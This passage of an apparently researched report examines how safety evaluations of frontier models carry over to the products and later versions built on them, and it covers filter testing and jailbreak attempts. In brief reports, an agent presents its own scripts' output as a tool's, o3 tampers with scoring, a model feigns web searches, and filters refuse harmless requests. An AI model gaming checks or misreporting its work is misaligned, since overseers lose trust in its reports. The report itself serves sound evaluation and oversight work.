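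Deep research was much stronger than OpenAI's earlier models in many areas. Even without browsing, it scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the university hacking exercises, although o1 had taken a slightly older set. It also beat o1 by 20 points on the software faults. But it did worse than the smaller o3-mini on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews. In a game where one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word, deep research won 24% of the time, compared with 62% for o3-mini.

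OpenAI rated the model Medium in all four categories that its framework then tracked: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It gave no scores for an ordinary version of o3 from the same period, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new underlying model and how much from training it to browse. Without that information, they can't determine how much of o3's capability the product passed on.

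### What ChatGPT agent added to o3

The comparison is easier for ChatGPT agent, because o3 had already been released and OpenAI tested the two side by side. In hacking exercises without browsing, the agent did slightly better than o3 at university level and slightly worse at the other two levels. It answered 91.4% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 95.4% for o3 with a browser, though OpenAI suspected that some answers in its key were wrong. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis of the system card, also describes the agent's performance as similar to that of earlier models such as o3.

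Yet Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk. Three months earlier, o3 had stayed below that level. The two differed mostly on tasks that require combining many sources.

Eight members of SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, tested a version of the agent that didn't refuse requests. They picked ten very hard biology questions that required thorough literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent had been no better than o3 and the questions equally hard, it would have got four or more right about one time in twenty. This suggests that the agent was better than o3 at these questions, but ten questions chosen because they depended on searching can't show how much better it was in general. On 15 hard virology questions that depended less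 on searching, the agent failed, as o3 had.

Partway through the tests, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. After this unplanned change, it scored below o3 on the two sets of questions SecureBio was using at the time. The product's advantage over the model seems to have come from the long searches.

Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours probing the agent. They found it better than earlier models at locating obscure publications and at handling several parts of a dangerous project in one request. In another exercise, it partly succeeded at a simulated task of obtaining a pathogen by getting around an established control. But it could not install a biological design tool, and instead wrote its own scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

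OpenAI separately asked seven biosecurity experts to use the agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could reduce days of research to minutes. They also found errors that could set a fairly experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars. Other specialists found that it did not significantly help design new threats that were both feasible and dangerous.

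OpenAI had no proof that the agent could help a novice make a weapon, but it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. Some of those improvements came from the browser, the terminal and the extra working time. Safety testing o3 alone would not have revealed them, so a company that has tested the underlying model still needs to test the product.

### One model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

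Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 provide the clearest published comparison because they have the same weights. In June 2026 Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, with filters covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building frontier AI. It offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, with the relevant filters removed.

The cybersecurity filter's first stage is a simple detector that monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. It passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps determine whether to block it. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. API customers get a refusal unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

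Anthropic published scores for both products on four tests of programming and computer use. The last column is calculated from those scores and gives the share of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 that Fable 5 kept:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (hard software repairs) | 69.2% | 80% | 80.3% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88.6% | 95% | 95.5% | 93% |
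| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 83.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 82.7% | 84.3% | 88.0% | 30% |

For ordinary programming, Fable 5 gave customers nearly all of Mythos 5's capability. The exception is Terminal-Bench, where the filters interrupted 20.9% of attempts and Opus 4.8 finished the work. If Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 had been the same on every task, these switches would have lowered Fable 5's score by about one point, but it fell by 3.7. The interrupted tasks may have been the ones where Mythos 5 helped most, or switching models partway through a task may hurt performance. Chance could also explain part of the drop.

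Outside testers found a lower rate of switching on a broader mix of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the research company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Some testers wanted a "pure" score for Fable 5 without Opus 4.8's help, while others wanted a "practical" score that included the refusals and switches. Customers choosing a product need the practical score, but the pure score is the right one for someone worried about the underlying model. None of the testers could independently test Mythos 5.

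The filters were meant to make the biggest difference in cybersecurity. One test gave the models known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and left out some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos 5 produced a full working attack in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 and Opus 4.8 5.56.

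Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, reasoning that the filters flagged these tests so consistently that Fable 5 must perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns (steps of the model's work). That is early in a run of up to 300 turns, but the stronger model may already have found a promising line of attack, which Opus 4.8 would inherit. A score for Fable 5 with the switch to Opus 4.8 in place would have shown whether the two perform alike.

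### How well the filters held

Anthropic also reported several attempts to break the cybersecurity filters. It gave attackers tasks, such as writing ransomware, that its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than the tested model's lack of skill.

In one test, an automated attacker could split a task into harmless-looking pieces and start again whenever the filters blocked it. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks. With their normal safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed 57% and Opus 4.7 completed 73%. A public competition run with the security company Gray Swan drew about 100,000 attempts against similar filters on Opus 4.8, and two succeeded, both on simpler tasks. None of the 2,000 attempts in a private competition against Fable 5 succeeded.

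Specialists with more time did better. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way to get answers to single questions about attacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but it couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, needed five days to adapt a method that made Opus 4.8 exploit a Firefox weakness despite filters very similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic had expected the filters to withstand top experts for several days but not indefinitely.

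The public contestants had no API access for large automated attacks and, unlike the automated attacker, could not rewind a conversation after a block.

Because older models could usually do the tasks in these tests, a success proves that the filters failed, but not that the attacker obtained the extra ability that sets Mythos 5 apart. For example, someone who tricks Fable 5 into writing simple ransomware may have gained only what Opus 4.6 could already provide.

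SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a dispute of this kind. A hacker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards shortly after launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic later acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It began working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Quartz (2026) reported. The proposed scale runs from 0 to 4 and rightly starts with how much capability the jailbreak adds. It also covers the range of tasks the jailbreak opens up, how easily people could use it to do harm and how easily they could discover it.

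According to SecurityBrief UK, Fable 5 also blocks some harmless requests, because it has a wider safety margin than earlier models and its filters cannot clearly identify those requests as safe. Anthropic can adjust this margin. It made its later Claude Opus 5 hand over cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A developer can therefore change how much of a model's capability a product passes on without changing the model's weights.

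### Testing before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, proposed that developers publish two sets of results. One tests a version of the model that refuses nothing, to estimate the harm possible if someone gets past every safeguard or steals the weights. The other tests the model with its refusals and filters, to estimate what a person can get from it as sold. They treat the second estimate as a lower bound because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks.

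They set out four combinations:

| | The protected model refuses dangerous requests | The protected model often helps with them |
|---|---|---|
| The unprotected model has no dangerous ability | Probably safe to offer as a service or as a download | May be safe for now, but the developer should fix the safeguards before building a stronger model |
| The unprotected model has a dangerous ability | May be safe as a controlled service, but not as a download | Needs stronger safeguards before any deployment |

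Fable 5 belongs in the bottom left. A regulator who saw only its results with filters might treat it like Opus 4.8 and pay little attention to how Anthropic guards the weights, while one who saw only the Mythos 5 results might think that every subscriber had access to expert-level hacking abilities. Anthropic thought that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, which Fable 5's filters would not prevent.

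Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice and found that developers rarely published results for both the protected model and a version that seldom refused. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model, and Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and 3.5 covered dangerous abilities only in a version that seldom refused. Bowen and colleagues praised OpenAI's o1 card for giving both. Outside evaluators mostly tested protected models, perhaps because companies gave them no other version. That has changed at least in Britain, where the government's testers now switch off some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

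The proposal would legally require companies to give both the unprotected and the protected test results to approved government bodies, and would set a minimum standard for what the public sees. It suits products built on unreleased models particularly well, because the unprotected results describe the model and a company can produce them once and publish them with the first product. The company would then need to repeat only the protected tests for each new product or change of filter.

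Two sets of results don't isolate what the tools add unless the developer ran the same tests with and without them, as OpenAI did for deep research's browser.

### Copies and published results

An unreleased model can also affect the public when no product runs on it, for example through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller or cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One of them, a PhD student, expected companies to keep their strongest models unreleased and distil them into the cheaper ones that customers use. The student was outside the companies, but the prediction is plausible. Anthropic trained Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly on text generated by other models, which it did not name, and its staff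 used the unreleased Model 2 to generate data.

One of Fable 5's filters looks for customers trying to distil it, so companies evidently believe that a model's answers can pass on valuable ability. When a developer distils an unreleased model into a product, customers can use only the copy, not the stronger original. The copy learned from answers the developer selected, and it may fail at anything they left out. If those answers contained dangerous knowledge, the copy may have learned that too. The developer should therefore test the copy separately. A release-based rule would cover the copy as usual, while the original stayed unreleased.

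Companies can also publish what an internal model has produced. Mills's example was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic presented with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Anyone can check the proof and build on it, but they can't use the model to attempt another problem or design a weapon. The public sees one success that the company chose to announce, which is some evidence of how good the model is at its best but very little evidence of how often it fails or what else it would do. A published result can itself be dangerous, for instance if it describes a method of attack, and testing the model won't contain that danger because it lies in the document.

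### The missing comparison

For open-ended agents, the evidence supports treating a product's launch as a release of its model for most purposes. Fable 5 kept at least 93% of the new model's lead on three of four tests, and ChatGPT agent roughly matched o3 and exceeded it at searching. A lighter public check might be reasonable for an ability that the developer has deliberately filtered, if someone outside the company has tested the filter. None of these tests measured a scanner that returns only patches, so neither conclusion extends to one. Judging by its design, such a product probably passes on much less of its model's capability.

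The evidence lacks a direct test of the same dangerous tasks in three conditions: the underlying model without safeguards, the product used by an ordinary customer, and the product attacked by experts with a fixed amount of time. The tasks would have to be hard enough that only the new model could do them. The results would show what share of the model's extra ability the ordinary customers and the experts each obtained, much as the table of programming scores does for Fable 5's ordinary users.

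Most outsiders can't run this test because they can't get the model without its safeguards. AISI came close in June 2026. It had early versions of Mythos 5 to test the model's abilities and the final Fable 5 filters to test the safeguards, but it reported on the two separately.

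## Whether safety tests of one version hold for another

AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5, as is normal. Testing takes days or weeks, and developers often keep training the model during that time, so published results frequently come from a different version than the one customers use.

If results usually carry over between versions, a company can publish one good report on a model and add a page for each product that runs on it. Subscribers to the invented company's February agent would then lose little by getting the April report on version B instead of a report on their agent, apart from the two-month wait. If results often fail to carry over, a report on either the agent or version B would be of little use to people using the other.

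There is little evidence on whether safety tests of one version hold for another. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's o3, the company's overall judgement of the danger stayed the same between versions, but many of the individual test results changed.

### Why two versions can behave differently

Further training changes a model's weights, which can affect more than the skill the developer wants to improve. A model that learns to browse may also refuse more or fewer requests, or become less willing to admit that it doesn't know something. OpenAI trained deep research on new browsing tasks and combined safety data from the older o1 model with new data written for browsing.

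The same tool can help one model more than another. OpenAI (2025) reported in the o3 card that browsing added seven percentage points to o3's score on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how but nothing to the score of the smaller o4-mini. A company therefore can't assume that a browser will add as much to its next model as it did to the one tested.

Safeguards can change a model's test results even when its abilities stay the same. On 55 handwritten requests for personal data, OpenAI's deep research followed the company's privacy policy 96% of the time with its safeguards and 69% of the time without them.

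The last cause is the amount of computation a model uses for each answer. In December 2024, ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on visual puzzles, ran a preview of o3 at two settings. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on a harder set of puzzles, reports that the preview solved 76% of the puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. A safety test at the cheaper setting could miss an ability that appears only at the more expensive one.

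### Three versions of o3

OpenAI showed o3 to the public in December 2024, used an early version in deep research in February 2025, and released the model in April. On the day of the release, ARC Prize updated its December announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, to note that OpenAI had confirmed the released model was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

ARC Prize then ran the same puzzles on the released model. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the model had answered so few. The 82% was probably also too high, since the model tended to do better on the puzzles it answered first.

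The two versions differed in at least five ways. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and that customers could not get as much computing power per answer as the preview had used. The released version could also handle images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the puzzle dataset but had not directly trained the released model on it. Because these changes came together, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from weaker reasoning and how much from less computing power or less training on the puzzles.

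A mathematics test gave a similar result. In December, OpenAI claimed that o3 solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, but the research group Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports. The test had also grown from 180 problems to 290. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the production model was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

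The December scores for o3 overstated the abilities of the version that was released. For safety purposes, overestimating a model's abilities is better than underestimating them, because a company that tests a stronger version than it sells will prepare for more danger than its customers can cause. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a model's conduct, because a weaker version may still refuse fewer harmful requests or mislead its users more often.

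The February version can be compared with the April one through their system cards:

| Test | Deep research, February 2025 | o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school hacking exercises solved, no browsing | 82% | 89% |
| University hacking exercises solved, no browsing | 55% | 68% |
| Professional hacking exercises solved, no browsing | 47% | 59% |
| Questions about people answered correctly | 86% | 59% |
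| Made-up answers to those questions | 13% | 33% |
| Ambiguous questions where "unknown" is the right answer | 63% | 94% |
| Safe responses to a standard set of jailbreaks | 93% | 97% |

For hacking, by contrast, a reader who relied on the February card would have underestimated the model that OpenAI released 50 days later. OpenAI attributed the improvement over its earlier models to better use of tools and of long attempts.

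Deep research did much better on questions about people, probably because it looked up the answers. It did much worse on the ambiguous questions, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks the facts. OpenAI may have changed the tests or their settings between the two cards, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, nobody could have predicted the scores in the right-hand column from those in the left-hand one.

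OpenAI's broad conclusions changed much less. In April it repeated its February judgement that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. On the long questions about making a biological threat, o3 performed much like deep research, both with and without refusals. A subscriber could therefore have read either card and got roughly the right idea of the biological risk. But a small change can push a model on the cusp over the threshold, and in July OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High.

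### Which version the outside testers had

Reports by outside testers are often vague about which version they tested. In December 2024, the American and British government institutes published a joint evaluation of "a version of" OpenAI's o1, which they then called simply o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the versions it was considering for launch. METR tested earlier checkpoints for 15 days. It found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of task attempts and successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of one task. Testers looking for unsafe answers to images received several near-final checkpoints during their work, and OpenAI combined the results. If one checkpoint behaved badly and the next behaved well, the combined results would not show the difference.

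METR had less time to test o3 than it wanted. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR expected o3 could score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities, and that METR did not consider testing before launch a sufficient safeguard on its own.

A former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well hold for a checkpoint from the last week of training but not for one from two months earlier. OpenAI could settle the matter by running a few of the same tests on the checkpoint and the final model and publishing the scores.

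Time limits on testing and changing versions make each other worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators still usually get days instead of weeks to test a model. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to a version after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. Keeping access is especially hard for a model inside an agent, because outsiders cannot request it by name even while it is in use.

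### Whether outsiders can match a test to a product

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines whether the public can link a company's safety results to the system it is running. The paper defines a silent update as a change that affects users without any public notice connecting it to a version and a date. The change can be new weights, a new filter or new standing instructions.

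They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One person used public documents and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions about each company, worth up to 37 points in total. The questions covered topics such as version labels, notices of changes and safety reports. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The average score was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

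| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned labels in its API | 9 |
| Publishes safety figures | 7 |
| Compares safety results across successive versions | 6 |
| Names the exact version it tested, by a label customers can use | 1 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the version in service is the one it tested | 0 |

Anthropic was the only company that named the version it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. Some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, so they don't describe the version it sells. Taking the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but customers can't use it to learn what a particular product does.

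Published safety results can be hard to match to the version people use. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't explain how those names correspond to the version OpenAI offered through its API, which was labelled with the date 7 August 2025. DeepSeek kept the label "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the model behind it through ten documented releases. None of the seven companies that run a chat app disclosed which dated version the app was using.

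Refusals can also differ when another company offers the model. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models with content filters that are not part of OpenAI's own API, so a customer could get different refusals from the two services even when the model and its name are the same.

An outsider could try to test for changes directly, but six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors.

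The scores measure what companies disclose, so they can't show whether any company swapped a tested model for an untested one. A company with a low score may keep perfect internal records and may send them to a regulator in confidence. High scores also don't rule out the sale of a dangerous model. Small differences between companies are unreliable because there was only one scorer. The zero in the last row is more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

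### Predicting behaviour from past conversations

OpenAI has usage data that outsiders lack. In July 2026 its researchers published a way to estimate how a new model will behave once people use it (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the launch, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in the simulated replies.

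The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four launches in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before looking at the real results, although they had improved the method after the model came out. They tested the method on the other launches in hindsight.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, little better than chance.

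Predicted and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a crude forecast would get their order roughly right.

A company that relies on an old card assumes that nothing has changed since the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than that assumption. Nine of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the simulation was closer than the old rate for only three of them. The other 11 had changed more, and the simulation was closer for eight of those. Old results were therefore a decent guide to about half of the behaviours, but nobody could have known which half without new tests.

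The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

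They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI had altered the standing instructions and other settings during these periods, and users' requests may have changed too. This is some evidence that a system's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, which Abraham and Bucknall could not observe from outside.

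The method is least useful for the products that matter most here. The main study excluded API customers, business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file. A company launching its first web-browsing agent has no earlier conversations with one to replay. Rare disasters are also hard to find this way. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

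Williams and colleagues made some progress with agents by using a second model to imitate the responses of tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the second model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, a model trying to tell the real sessions from the imitations did little better than chance. But imitating existing tools, even realistically, can't show what people will do with a new tool.

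Independent testers can use a weaker form of the method on any company's model they can access. Using a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the researchers predicted which of two models would behave better and were right 63.9% of the time.

### Labels, addenda and lists of products

The easiest remedy is to give each version a fixed label, printed in the safety report and shown in the product. The label could be a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file does. Replicate, a hosting company, already identifies its models this way. A hash would suit an unreleased model because it doesn't reveal the model's name or how it works. The invented company could publish one for version A in February, and in April readers could see that version B had a different one.

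A label based on a hash of the model's weights would show customers that the model had changed, but not by how much, since a tiny correction and two months of training both produce a new hash. Customers could therefore use the label to know when to question old test results, but not to determine whether those results still hold. The label would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions, which a hash of the weights leaves out. Because the model runs on the company's computers, customers would have to trust the label unless an auditor checked it.

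A short addendum can help show whether earlier safety tests still apply. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* names two checkpoints, a near-final one and the launched one, which had small improvements from further training. OpenAI judged that the attack tests and two persuasion studies on the near-final checkpoint "remain valid", and ran all other tests on the launched one. This is a good example for an addendum to follow, because readers know which results OpenAI carried over. Adding both checkpoints' scores on a few shared tests would improve it by letting readers judge OpenAI's claim for themselves.

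A card could also list every product that runs on the model, with dates. Subscribers to an agent could then find the right report, and outsiders would notice when a company moved a product to a model with no report. The list would need regular updates because companies change models without renaming products. OpenAI has taken a small step by marking its online o3 card as describing a system "no longer in production" and linking to the current card. The same page misdates the card to March 2024, more than a year before o3 came out, so somebody would have to check such lists for errors.

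None of these remedies forces a company to test again. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to address this. A large change in ability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in ordinary behaviour would require the company to update its documents. A change to a component, such as a filter or a tool, would require a public notice within a set time. They do not specify exact thresholds, and they warn that companies might tune their models to the chosen tests while other behaviour got worse. Changing the questions regularly, or keeping some secret, would help prevent this.

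### A retest rule applied to a fine-tuned agent

Suppose the invented company has fully tested a general model and then fine-tunes it into an agent with a browser and a terminal. Before launch, it must run a short set of screening tests on the agent and compare the results with those of the original model. The numbers here are invented:

| Screening test | Original model | Agent with its tools | Limit | What the company must do |
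|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved, out of 200 | 80 (40%) | 112 (56%) | A rise of 10 points | Repeat the full hacking tests |
| Biology questions answered correctly, out of 200 | 102 (51%) | 108 (54%) | A rise of 10 points | Carry over the old result in an addendum |
| Harmful requests answered, out of 1,000 | 20 | 35 | A rise of one half | Repeat the full refusal tests |
| Tools that act on outside systems | None | Browser and terminal | Any new tool | Test the tools, for instance against malicious web pages |

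The agent needs three new sets of tests and one page on biology. The company publishes the table with the agent, so readers can see why it skipped the rest.

Whether a limit catches a change like this depends on how it is written. The share of harmful requests that the agent refused fell only from 98% to 96.5%, but the number it answered rose by three-quarters. A limit of two percentage points would have allowed this change. The size of the test matters too. With 1,000 requests, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty-five. With 200 requests, the same rates would give four failures and seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

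The company must also screen the agent with the tools and working time it will have when customers use it. Without the tools, this agent might have solved 92 of the hacking tasks (46%) and stayed under the limit. The biology result is somewhat suspect for the same reason. ChatGPT agent outperformed o3 in biology mainly on long searches, which a set of quick questions would not test.

Later versions should be compared with the last one that had a full test. Otherwise a company could raise the hacking score from 40% to 46%, then to 52% and 58%, without exceeding ten points in any one step. The second update, at 52%, would already require a full retest if it were compared with the original 40%.

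The ten-point limit gives a sensible result for o3. Between the February and April cards, the model's scores rose by 13 points on the university hacking exercises and 12 on the professional ones, so the limit would have required OpenAI to repeat its full hacking tests, which it did. A published limit of this kind would also help outsiders check a developer's decision that a model is not "substantially modified" under Californian law, or is similar enough to an older one for lighter duties under Europe's Code of Practice.
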